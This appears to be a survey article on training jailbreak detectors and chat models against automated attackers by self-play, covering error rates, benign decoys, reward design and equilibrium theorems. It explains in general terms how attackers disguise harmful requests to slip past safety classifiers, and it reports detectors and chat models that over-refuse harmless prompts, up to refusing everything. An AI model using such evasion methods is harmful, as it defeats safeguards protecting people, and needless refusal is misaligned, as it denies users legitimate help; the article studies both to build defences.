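# Training jailbreak detectors by self-play, and the use of benign decoys to limit false alarms

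## What is a jailbreak detector, and how are its errors measured?

A jailbreak detector is a classifier that reads the traffic between users and a chat model, called the target model, and flags attempts to get harmful help. The target model's developer has trained it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building weapons or running frauds, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get that help anyway. The detector is a separate program, often a smaller language model fine-tuned on labelled prompts. It labels a prompt or a conversation harmful or benign, and if the label is harmful, the service usually shows a stock refusal instead of an answer. Papers also call the detector a guard, a guardrail, a safety classifier or a supervisor.

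### Where the detector sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak detectors, sorts them by whether they act before the target model receives the prompt, while it computes, or after it has written an answer. A detector that reads only the prompt can stop an attack before the target model runs, but it has to judge the request without knowing what the answer would be. A detector that reads only the answer can miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. Detectors that act while the model computes use its internal activations, so only someone with access to those internals can run them.

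A detector can also read the prompt and answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier", built at the AI company Anthropic, that checks the prompt first and then keeps checking the answer as the target model produces it, with the prompt still in view. People whom Anthropic paid to attack the system found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older pair of separate prompt and answer classifiers. That is about half the rate, with roughly 50% more computation. The comparison is limited because two findings is a small number and the two systems protected different target models, though the researchers doubt that the difference in models mattered much.

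### Training the detector or training the target model

A developer can also respond to new jailbreaks by training the target model itself to refuse them, which changes the weights of the model that everybody uses. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DARWIN* that such training can make the model less useful and benefits only that model, whereas a detector leaves the target model unchanged and can be used with other models. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) add in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* that retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its refusals may lag months behind the latest jailbreaks, while developers can update a small classifier with new examples much more often.

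The detector adds delay and computation (about 23% more computation for the first version of Anthropic's system, according to Cunningham and colleagues), and it blocks some harmless requests by mistake. It does not replace refusal training, and an attack on a system that uses both has to get past both.

The most common number in the field is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that succeed, but papers differ on what counts as success. Wang and colleagues count an attempt only if it passes the detector and the target model then gives the harmful answer. They use a separate "pass guardrail rate" for the share of attempts that pass the detector, whatever the target model does next. If a detector misses 5% of attacks and the target model gives the harmful answer to a fifth of those, the pass guardrail rate is 5% and the ASR is 1%.

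An ASR also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Qi and colleagues use an attacker that rewrites harmful requests to get past a defence, and they define its goal so that a request counts as a success if any of the available rewrites works. If a detector missed each rewrite with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, ten tries would produce at least one success about 40% of the time. Real tries are not independent, so this figure is only illustrative. An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing which defences were running and how many tries the attacker had.

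### Scores, thresholds and the two error rates

Most detectors do not produce a yes or no directly. They produce a score, with higher values for prompts that look more harmful, and flag a prompt when its score exceeds a threshold. Two rates describe the result:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. Some papers call it unsafe recall or the detection rate. One minus the TPR is the miss rate, also called the false negative rate.
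- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that the detector flags. Some papers report the benign pass rate instead, which is one minus the FPR.

Lowering the threshold raises each rate or leaves it unchanged, and raising the threshold does the reverse. The pair of rates at a chosen threshold is the detector's operating point.

A common way to choose the threshold is to start with a limit on false alarms. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) fix a maximum FPR, say 1%, run the detector on a set of benign prompts, and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of those prompts exceed. With 1,000 benign prompts, ten would score above the threshold. The TPR is the share of attacks that score above it. Cunningham and colleagues similarly calibrated their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with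 chatbots. The limit holds only to the extent that the benign prompts used for calibration resemble those that arrive later.

Plotting the TPR against the FPR at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at the left edge, which means the detector can catch most attacks while flagging few harmless prompts. A detector that guesses at random gives a straight diagonal line between the two endpoints.

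Researchers often summarize the curve with one number, the area under it (AUROC). This equals the probability that a randomly drawn attack scores higher than a randomly drawn benign prompt, counting ties as half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Tehabsim and colleagues warn that a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks of some kind at a low FPR. For example, suppose 5% of benign prompts score above every attack and the other 95% score below every attack. The AUROC is 0.95, but an FPR of 1% requires a threshold among the high-scoring benign prompts, above all the attacks, so the TPR is zero.

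A TPR quoted alone is even less informative, since a program that flags every prompt has a TPR of 100%. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent test of 33 systems from 17 developers, found that the commercial product Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks, the highest rate of any system tested on that task, but also flagged 81.9% of benign prompts. These benign prompts were harmless requests that the testers had put into the forms that jailbreaks take. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), an earlier test from the same research centre, found that Lakera's product flagged 10.1% of plainly worded benign prompts. The product may have changed between the two tests, so they do not isolate the effect of the wording, but they show why an FPR needs a description of the benign prompts used to measure it.

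### Why small false positive rates matter

Attacks are rare among the prompts that a popular service receives, so even a detector with a low FPR can raise more false alarms than correct ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 prompts that includes 1,000 attacks, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% flags 950 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. About 9% of its 10,940 flags are correct.

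| TPR | FPR | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41.2% |

Catching every single attack barely moves the share of correct flags. Cutting the FPR to a tenth moves it from about 9% to about 49%, and even a detector that misses 30% of attacks does far better on this count if its FPR is 0.1%. The share of flags that are right is called precision. With r for the proportion of attacks in the traffic, *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting phishing websites, gives it as

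precision = (TPR × r) / (TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r)).

When r is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless the FPR is tiny as well.

Computer security researchers have long known about this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about twenty of them left by intruders. He calculated that even if a detector caught every intrusion, its FPR would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. He expected that a security officer who mostly saw false alarms would soon ignore all of them. He acknowledged that his frequencies were guesses, but the share of alarms that are real would still depend on the FPR if the exact values were different.

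A measured example closer to chat models comes from *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), which studies detectors of attacks that divert tool-using language models from their task. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks at 2% of cases and a threshold aimed at catching 80% of them, it raised about twelve false alerts for every true one.

The harm done by a false alarm depends on what the service does with a flag. If a flag blocks the answer, the 9,990 harmless prompts in the first row of the table are all wrongly refused. If a flag sends the case to a human reviewer, each false alarm takes up the reviewer's time. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter whose 1% FPR sends 500 legitimate messages a day to analysts. At an FPR of 1.5%, it would send 750. A flag can also trigger a second classifier that needs more computation,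 in which case a high FPR at the first stage is tolerable. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' system, the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic. Their final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, including correct flags, so its FPR on that traffic cannot have been much above 0.05%. That system looks only for a narrow class of dangers, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a detector that covered more kinds of harm would have more chances to make mistakes.

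### What a fixed training set leaves out

The obvious way to build a detector, which is to train a classifier on labelled examples of known jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, has two shortcomings.

Attacks change over time. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data and did not retrain it, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

The other problem is that ordinary harmless prompts, such as short questions, pieces of code and requests to fix a paragraph, do not look like jailbreaks, which tend to wrap the request in something elaborate. If every elaborate prompt in the training set is harmful, a classifier can label all of them correctly by flagging the wrapping and ignoring the request inside, so training does not correct this behavior.

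Several tests suggest that real detectors have learned something like this. On harmless requests in jailbreak form, Waibl and colleagues found a median FPR of 50.4% for specialised detectors, against 14.2% for general-purpose language models asked to judge the prompt. They conclude that the specialised systems "key on adversarial form rather than harmful intent". The exact percentages deserve some caution, because all the benign prompts in one of the four test sets were built from a single harmless request. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post presenting the 2025 results of Mariaccia and colleagues, reports that detectors flagged questions in jailbreak templates even when the question was how to make hot chocolate. Relying on form also causes misses. In the same tests, the detector LLM Guard flagged none of the plainly worded harmful prompts in nine of eleven categories of harm.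 The testers argue that this matters even if LLM Guard was built to recognise only jailbreaks, because a deployed filter also meets blunt requests.

Related defences have the same weakness. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) examined defences against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take over the model that reads it. These defences responded to a phrase's position, particular trigger words and the topic. Their high rejection rates on attacks hid failures on harmless inputs.

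Several groups have tried to remedy this with *benign decoys*, which are harmless prompts that resemble attacks in form or topic and are labeled "benign" in training. For example, a user might set up a long role-play in an imaginary kingdom, cast the chat model as the royal baker, lay down rules for staying in character, and finally ask for the palace bread recipe. A detector that has learned to flag elaborate role-play will wrongly flag this prompt, and training on the prompt pushes the detector to use the request instead. Qi and colleagues generate such decoys by running benign requests through the same disguising procedure as harmful ones. Other decoys share an attack's topic but not its form.

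Whether the bread prompt should pass is partly a policy choice. A company might reasonably treat any jailbreak wrapper as suspicious, even around a harmless request, since the sender may be testing whether the wrapper works before using it for a harmful one. Mariaccia and colleagues left harmless requests in jailbreak form out of their overall score because they found them ambiguous. Waibl and colleagues label them benign because they are measuring harmful intent. A detector trained with decoys is also trained to pass such prompts, so a tester who considers every jailbreak wrapper suspicious would count some of its correct answers as misses.

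Decoys are meant to reduce false alarms on harmless prompts. To help the detector keep up with changing attacks, researchers have proposed self-play, in which an attacker model keeps writing new attacks against the current detector and the detector learns from each round. Self-play may not produce a better detector than training on a large, varied, fixed set of attacks, in which case the added complexity is wasted. Decoys should lower the FPR, but they might also teach the detector to let some real attacks through. Even a detector that does well against the attacker model it trained with might miss attacks that other people invent later.

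## How can an attacker and a detector be trained against each other?

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that a model gets wrong and add them to its training data with the right labels. Self-play is a form of adversarial training in which an attacker model searches for these inputs.

### From image classifiers to Redwood's injury filter

Much of the work on adversarial training concerns image classifiers. *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a game over the classifier's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The attacker adds noise to the input to raise the loss, and the defender adjusts the classifier to keep the loss low even under the worst noise. The paper cites Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) and Madry and colleagues (2017). Most of this research allows only tiny changes to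 the picture, so a picture of a cat still shows a cat after the attack, and nobody has to check the label. With text, changing a few words can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so the original label may no longer be correct.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the method on text with people as the attackers. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to read three sentences of a story and flag a proposed fourth if it introduced an injury. The classifier then filtered the output of a story-writing language model. They trained the first version on about 166,000 labelled snippets of fan fiction completed by the language model.

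Three rounds of attack followed. In the first, contractors wrote snippets by hand while a web page showed them the classifier's score, and they could submit any snippet that they considered injurious and scored below 5%. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still let through. In the third, contractors edited injurious snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. People labelled the results, and after each round the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

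Contractors needed 20 minutes on average to find a successful attack on the original classifier by hand and 13 minutes with the tool. For the final classifier, they needed 44 minutes by hand (95% confidence interval 31 to 67) and 26 minutes with the tool. The training made no visible difference on ordinary stories, where every version missed two or three of 2,447 injuries and had an FPR of about 25%. The story filter could tolerate this many false alarms because the language model could write another sentence. A chat service cannot replace its user's prompt in the same way, so a jailbreak detector with that FPR would be of little use.

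The Redwood team later decided that its first announcement of these results had been too positive. Using the tool, one of its researchers took about 40 minutes to write a passage that described a graphic injury but that the final classifier gave only a 0.1% chance of containing one. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, and many contractors had found a simple tactic and repeated it. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of these attacks, rather than becoming better at detecting injuries in general. Retraining after each of many small rounds might have forced the contractors to find other tactics.

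Many small rounds take a lot of human time when each example takes a person 13 minutes or more, so an automated attacker is attractive. Ziegler and colleagues had tried one without success. They had no automatic way to check whether a new snippet was injurious, so they rewarded a language model for writing snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. They wanted injurious snippets that one classifier had missed, but the model often wrote harmless ones that one classifier wrongly flagged. Its outputs also had little variety, a problem called mode collapse. They saw a deeper difficulty too, which was that if the attacker could identify injurious snippets more accurately than the classifier, one could extract that ability and use it as a better classifier.

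Work on jailbreak detectors avoids much of this by starting from requests whose labels are already known. The attacker only has to change how a request looks while keeping the underlying request the same, so it does not have to identify what is harmful.

### One round, step by step

The details differ between systems, but a typical round goes like this:

1. The developers draw seed prompts, some harmful and some benign, from labelled collections.
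2. The attacker rewrites each seed, often several times.
3. Another language model compares each rewrite with its seed and discards it if the request has changed. This is the intent check.
4. The current detector scores the remaining rewrites.
5. The developers keep the rewrites that should teach the detector most, chiefly those it got wrong, and give each one the label of its seed.
6. The detector trains on these examples, usually together with plain prompts or examples from earlier rounds.
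7. The attacker learns which of its rewrites fooled the detector, and the next round begins.

The selection in step 5 can be strict or loose. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) add only the rewrites that their detector, DuoGuard, misclassified. This concentrates the training set on the detector's errors, but new examples accumulate slowly when the detector is good. At 95% accuracy, 20 rewrites yield one new example on average. Qi and colleagues try up to 20 rewrites of each seed, stop at the first that fools the detector, and keep the last one if none does. Their detector therefore also trains on attacks that it already catches.

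Other systems grade examples by difficulty. *CHILLGuard* (2026) describes a detector for Chinese. The generator also scores the quality of its own prompts, and the developers use that score, the true label and the detector's answer to sort the prompts into four difficulty levels. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a detector in commercial use whose current version rates the difficulty of examples for its next training set. Each training round starts only after the system has confirmed a new failure in service.

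Developers also have to choose where each round of retraining starts. Deng and colleagues retrain their detector from scratch every round on a growing training set, because they found this more stable. Qi and colleagues continue from the previous round's detector, which takes less computation but may cause the detector to lose some of what it learned earlier.

### The attacker's reward

Write x for the seed, y for its label and x′ for the rewrite. The attacker's reward is then a product of two terms:

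reward = [x′ keeps the intent of x] × [the detector gives x′ a label other than y].

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so the attacker earns 1 only when both statements are true. Success means that the detector passes the rewrite of a harmful seed or flags the rewrite of a benign one.

The second term can be graded. Deng and colleagues use −log p(y | x′), where p(y | x′) is the probability that the detector gives to the correct label. If a rewrite lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.6, the detector still answers correctly and the yes-or-no reward stays at zero, but the graded reward rises from 0.01 to 0.51, so the attacker is rewarded for partial progress.

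Without the first term, the attacker can earn its reward most easily by writing harmless prompts. Given a request for a phishing email, for example, it could write a question about how spam filters work, which the detector would correctly pass. The question would still inherit the label "harmful" from the original request and enter the training set as a missed attack, so the next detector would learn to flag questions about spam filters.

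Selecting only the rewrites that appear to fool the detector raises the share of wrong labels well above the share of rewrites that have drifted into harmless text. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 rewrites of harmful seeds have drifted. A detector that catches 95% of the 900 real attacks misses 45. If it also correctly passes 99 of the 100 harmless rewrites, 144 rewrites appear to have fooled it, and 69% of those are mislabeled. An intent check that removes 90% of the drifted rewrites lowers that share to 18%. If the detector improves and catches 99% of real attacks, it misses only nine, and about half of the selected rewrites are mislabeled even with the same check. An intent check that is good enough in the first round may therefore become inadequate as the detector improves.

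The rewrite of a benign seed can also become harmful. If the detector flags it, a round without checks would still label it benign and teach the detector to let such prompts through. Qi and colleagues therefore check rewrites of both harmful and benign seeds. Their checking model drops a rewrite if the task has changed, become vague or gained a new goal, or if the seed's label is no longer correct. Deng and colleagues give the generator different instructions for harmful and harmless seeds, to help the labels stay correct.

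Any intent check will make mistakes, and a strict one may reject useful attacks. When Qi and colleagues measure attacks on detectors, they tell the judge to consider only what the rewrite itself supports and to count unresolved ambiguity as a failure to keep the intent. This keeps labels clean, but it also discards any attack that hides its purpose so well that the judge cannot find it. Some of those rewrites may be the ones the detector most needs to see. An attacker that trains for long against one checking model might also learn to exploit that model's mistakes, and then the first term of the reward no longer measures what it should.

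### The detector's loss, and why benign prompts must be in the game

The detector trains on the rewrites and on the original seeds, and its loss in general form is

loss = average of −log p(y | x′) + λ × average of −log p(y | x).

The cross-entropy, −log p, is near zero when the detector gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The first average trains the detector to correct its mistakes on disguised prompts, and the second keeps it accurate on plain ones. The weight λ sets the balance between them, and Qi and colleagues set it to 1. The label y always comes from the seed, because a detector trained on its own predictions would learn to repeat its errors.

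With the graded reward, the attacker tries to raise the same quantity that the detector tries to lower, so papers call this a minimax game. Deng and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Suppose that all the seeds are harmful. A detector that flags every prompt then labels every training example correctly, so its loss is zero and the attacker can never earn another reward. By these measures, training appears to be a complete success. The detector's TPR is 100%, but so is its FPR. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR, is therefore 50%, the same as for a coin toss.

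The remedy is to include benign prompts in training, so that the detector is penalized for flagging everything. The proportion varies between papers. Nine in ten of Qi and colleagues' training examples are benign. *MAGIC* (2026), in which the defender is the chat model itself, uses equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, and *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains whole populations of attackers and defenders, uses 30% benign. *CHASE* (2026) leaves benign prompts out of one stage of training because its defender, a chat model, already answered them well and had almost nothing to learn from them. But the reward for that stage doesn't discourage the model from refusing harmless requests, so the method depends on the model continuing to answer them as it did before.

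A detector trained partly on plain benign prompts cannot succeed by flagging everything, but it can still succeed by flagging every disguised prompt unless the attacker disguises benign prompts too. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which also uses a chat model as the defender, requires the attacker to rewrite a plain benign request so that it looks like a jailbreak but stays on topic and still counts as benign under a separate safety classifier. The attacker loses if the chat model recognises the request as harmless and complies.

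### A toy game with two disguises

Even with the right reward and loss, training each side against the other's latest version can go round in circles. Imagine that only two disguises exist, A and B, and that the developers can tune the detector to one or the other. It catches 90% of attacks in the disguise it is tuned to and 30% of attacks in the other. The attacker's success rates, counting an attack as successful when the detector misses it, are then:

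| | Attacker uses A | Attacker uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Detector tuned to A | 10% | 70% |
| Detector tuned to B | 70% | 10% |

The detector is first tuned to A. The attacker's best response is B, which succeeds 70% of the time. When the developers retune the detector to B, the attacker goes back to A and again succeeds 70% of the time. However long this continues, the attacker's success rate returns to 70% after each of its moves. Developers who measured that rate right after each retuning would see 10% and might conclude that the training was working.

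A detector that used each tuning for a random half of the prompts would catch (90% + 30%) / 2 = 60% of attacks in either disguise, so the attacker would succeed 40% of the time. No other mixture is better, because using one tuning more often lowers the catch rate for the other disguise, which the attacker would then choose.

A real detector is usually a single classifier that may be able to learn both disguises well, in which case the conflict disappears. The toy game applies when the detector cannot fully learn both, for instance because it is small or because a limit on the FPR forces it to be selective. The game also resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained only on recent data loses skills it learned earlier. A detector that sees only disguise B for several rounds may forget A even if it has the capacity to learn both.

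The usual protection against cycling is to keep earlier attacks in the training data. Deng and colleagues never remove examples from their training set, so each new detector learns from the attacks of every earlier round. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) similarly describes adding a detector's failures to a common pool. Redwood also trained its classifiers on all the earlier attacks, and later versions caught more of the attacks that contractors had written against their predecessors. Attacks that fooled the final version worked nearly as well on earlier ones, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had not yet removed. If the detector had been cycling, old attacks would have started to work again.

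Developers can also keep past opponents to train against. A past attacker, for example, can produce new attacks in its old style. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against a suite of past defender models.

One way to look for cycles is to save every version of both sides and play all of them against each other. *FORK* (2026) does this for a guardrail that protects AI agents, with four updates of the attacker and four of the guardrail. An attack counts as successful if any of five attempts works. Each new attacker succeeded more often than its predecessor against the guardrail it had just trained on, but only by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points. With 65 test cases, all taken from the training set, that is about one to three cases. These gains are much smaller than the swings in the toy game. The paper still recommends keeping the old versions, because they put pressure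 on the guardrail that the latest attacker alone would not.

### Three ways to build the attacker

The simplest attacker is an ordinary language model that follows written instructions. Its collection of strategies grows, but its weights never change. In Zhou and colleagues' system, the defence is a set of instructions to the chat model. The attacker compares a failed attack with a similar one that worked, writes down what made the difference, and uses the note to revise the failed attack. Qi and colleagues keep a pool that grows from 50 strategies to 200. A new strategy enters only if it differs enough from those already there and succeeds in at least 80% of trials against a small chat model. After a failed attempt, the attacker picks the next strategy based on which sequences have worked before.

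Qi and colleagues argue that such a pool takes fewer resources than continually retraining an attacker and avoids forgetting, since each strategy stays available until somebody removes it. Developers can also read the pool and add newly published attacks by hand. However, the entry test rewards success against one particular chat model, so it excludes a disguise that would fool the detector but not that chat model. The attacker is also limited to rewrites that its fixed language model can produce from instructions.

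A second approach changes the attacker's weights. Deng and colleagues use preference learning, which trains the attacker on pairs of rewrites of the same seed, one that fooled the detector and one that did not, to make the successful kind more likely. *MAGIC* uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and shifts towards those that earn more reward. It trains the attacker and defender in turn, freezing one while the other learns, so that neither faces a changing opponent. An attacker trained this way can find rewrites that nobody has described in words.

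Training may also never get started. A common method of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task, so if all of them fail, the attacker has no better attempt to learn from. In *Peer Pressure*, training against a chat model stalled because an untrained attacker so rarely produced a rewrite that both stayed on topic and worked. The attacker first had to learn from existing examples, after which it succeeded on 41% of training cases. *MAGIC* also begins with supervised training on a collection of attacks, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains its attacker in advance so that the defender does not dominate. However, an attacker that starts from known attacks may stay close to them, which makes it less likely to discover new ones. The mode collapse that Redwood saw is also a risk, because the attacker is rewarded for fooling the detector but not for finding new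 ways to do so.

The third option is to train a population of attackers. In the toy game, if half the population used A and half used B, the detector would keep training against both, whereas a single attacker that always made its best response would use only one at a time. A population takes more compute, since ten attackers and ten detectors make a hundred pairings if every attacker plays every detector. Its members can also converge on the same trick, in which case ten attackers provide no more variety than one. Developers can instead use saved versions of a single attacker, which takes less compute but covers only the disguises that attacker has already found.

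## What has self-play shown when the defender is the chat model itself?

Most self-play research on jailbreaks trains the target model to refuse harmful requests rather than training a separate detector. The attacker's task is much the same in either case, so the findings on how to reward the attacker, keep its attacks varied and discourage the defender from rejecting everything should also be useful for detectors.

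Some of the problems in these studies are specific to chat models. Developers can compare a detector's label directly with the seed's label, but they need a judge to decide whether a chat model's answer is harmful. The judge in these studies is a safety classifier or another language model, so the chat model can inherit its mistakes. Training can also damage a chat model's other abilities, such as conversation, which a detector does not need. If a detector flags too many harmless prompts after training, its developers can raise its threshold. A chat model has no threshold, so its developers have to train it again if it refuses too much.

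In these studies, the ASR is the share of harmful prompts or harmful goals for which the judge classifies the chat model's response as harmful help. The compliance rate is the share of harmless requests that the chat model answers. One minus the compliance rate corresponds to a detector's FPR.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes Self-RedTeam, which is self-play in the strict sense because one language model plays both attacker and defender. The model is instructed first to rewrite a seed prompt and then to answer the rewrite. In each role it reasons before it writes, and the other role does not see that reasoning. A safety classifier called WildGuard classifies whether the rewrite and the answer are each harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

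The defender's reward has two parts. It gains points for a harmless answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing a harmful rewrite or answering a harmless one, and loses them for doing the opposite. If each part is worth one point (a choice made here for illustration), the main outcomes are:

| Rewrite | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
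| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The two rewards are zero-sum. Both roles also earn a small reward for using the right format, and the attacker earns another if WildGuard gives the rewrite the same label as the seed.

Half of the 26,000 seed prompts are benign, so that a defender that always refuses would average only one point, while a perfect defender would average two. The attacker rewrites half of the benign seeds and half of the harmful ones. The rest reach the defender unchanged, so a quarter of the defender's training prompts are unmodified benign requests.

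This reward also gives two points to a useless but harmless reply to a harmless request, because WildGuard checks only for harm and refusal. That may explain why training on the game alone made the models worse at conversation. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, won 36.9% of comparisons with a reference model before training and 21.0% afterwards. When the developers mixed in ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers, its win rate recovered to 38.1%, but the ASR on disguised attacks rose from 27.2% to 37.2%, a trade-off that a detector would not face.

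Even with the extra fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was half the original model's 74.2%. The attacks come from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of plain and disguised prompts, both harmful and benign. Compliance with the dataset's disguised benign prompts fell only from 99.2% to 96.9%. For Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the ASR fell from 67.5% to 21.4% and compliance from 98.4% to 93.6%.

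The safety improvement of "up to 95%" in the paper's abstract comes from plainly worded harmful requests, where the attack success rate against Llama was already low and fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Against an automated attack that spreads a request over several turns, the three Qwen models still failed on 62% to 80% of 50 harmful goals, compared with 76% to 88% before training.

Self-play also kept the attacker's output more varied. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play. The attacker facing a frozen defender drifted further from its seeds, too. Frequent updates to the defender may therefore reduce the mode collapse that Redwood saw, and the same should hold for a detector.

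### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

The Self-RedTeam paper also proves a theorem about an idealised version of its game. A judge scores each answer to a prompt −1 if it is unsafe and at least 0 if it is safe, and a refusal always scores 0. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium of this game, the defender's answer to every possible prompt scores at least 0.

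The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the average score at −1, so the equilibrium score could be no higher than −1. But the defender could raise the score to 0 by refusing everything. Since it could gain by changing its strategy, the game was not at equilibrium.

This result depends on several assumptions:

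- The judge is right. "Safe" means only that the judge scores the answer at 0 or more, so an attack that fools the judge as well falls outside the guarantee.
- A refusal is always possible, and the judge never counts it as unsafe.
- The attacker can send any prompt. If it has to stay close to its seeds, the guarantee covers only the prompts that it could write under that rule.
- Training has reached an exact equilibrium. The theorem describes the equilibrium but gives no assurance that training will get there, as the paper acknowledges.
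- The game is zero-sum. The rewards for format and for keeping the seed's label are not. The paper treats them as limits on the strategies that each side may use, which the actual training enforces only approximately.

The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, whereas chat models usually choose their answers partly at random. Suppose that for some prompt a good safe answer scores 0.5 and an unsafe answer scores −1, and that the defender gives the safe answer three times in four. Its average score on that prompt is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.125. An attacker that can hold the defender's score at 0 with other prompts gains nothing by sending this one, so the unsafe answers can persist at a Nash equilibrium.

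*MAGIC* closes this gap with a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give a best possible answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Since a refusal scores at least 0, a best possible answer cannot be unsafe. The guarantee is stronger mainly because the definition assumes more. The model sees only some prompts during training, and the theorem does not ensure that it will answer the others as well as possible.

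### The self-consistency critique

The theorem does not guarantee that the defender is useful. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, show that the same game has an equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything. If the attacker sends only malicious prompts, the defender's best possible score is 0, which it gets by always refusing. The attacker cannot gain by changing its prompts, because a defender that always refuses scores 0 on every prompt.

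The game has another equilibrium in which the defender is an ideal "oracle" that refuses malicious requests and answers harmless ones helpfully. The attacker still sends only malicious prompts, because any other prompt would give the defender a positive score, and the score is again 0. The two defenders differ only on harmless prompts, which the attacker never sends, so the game gives no reason to prefer the useful one.

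A detector that flags everything exploits the same weakness. However, the argument applies better to the idealised game than to Self-RedTeam as it was trained. La Malfa and colleagues leave the seeds out of their analysis and say that this loses no generality. But the seeds matter here because a quarter of the training prompts are plain harmless requests that the attacker never touches, and a defender that refuses them loses reward. The subgame-perfect equilibrium would also exclude constant refusal, provided that a helpful answer to a harmless prompt scores higher than a refusal.

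In practice, a model can still move a long way towards constant refusal. When Llama was trained with Self-RedTeam but without private reasoning, its ASR on WildJailbreak's disguised attacks fell to 2.4%, the lowest of all the versions trained from that model. But it complied with only 52.8% of disguised harmless prompts, even though the benign seeds reduced the reward for constant refusal.

La Malfa and colleagues' other objection is that the attacker and defender share the same weights. In their simplified notation, each training step moves the weights in the direction

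average of r(x′, a) × [∇ log π(a | x′) − ∇ log π(x′)],

where π(x′) is the probability that the model writes attack x′, π(a | x′) is the probability that it then gives answer a, and ∇ marks the change in the weights that would raise the quantity after it fastest. If the defender resists an attack and r is positive, the step makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. If the attack succeeds and r is negative, the step makes the harmful answer less likely and the attack more likely.

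La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes interfere with each other because they act on the same weights. The model learns to avoid writing attacks that it already resists, and it ends up with a compromise that is weak in both roles. They call this self-consistency. If they are right, the attacker stops challenging the defender, and a low attack success rate in training is weak evidence that the model is safe.

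Any attacker should learn to make failed attacks less likely, though, even one with its own weights, so this is not in itself a fault. The objection depends on how much an update for one role disturbs the other. In the analysis, this depends on the dot product of the two roles' gradients, but the algebra does not determine its sign or size. The analysis also leaves out the different instructions the model receives in each role, which might help a large network keep the roles apart. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the collision is serious.

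Their remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the original model and adds a small set of trainable weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each role. Updating the attacker's adapter doesn't change the defender's. The adapter settings they report each add 0.9% to 3.3% to the model's parameters, so training needs much less memory than updating the whole model.

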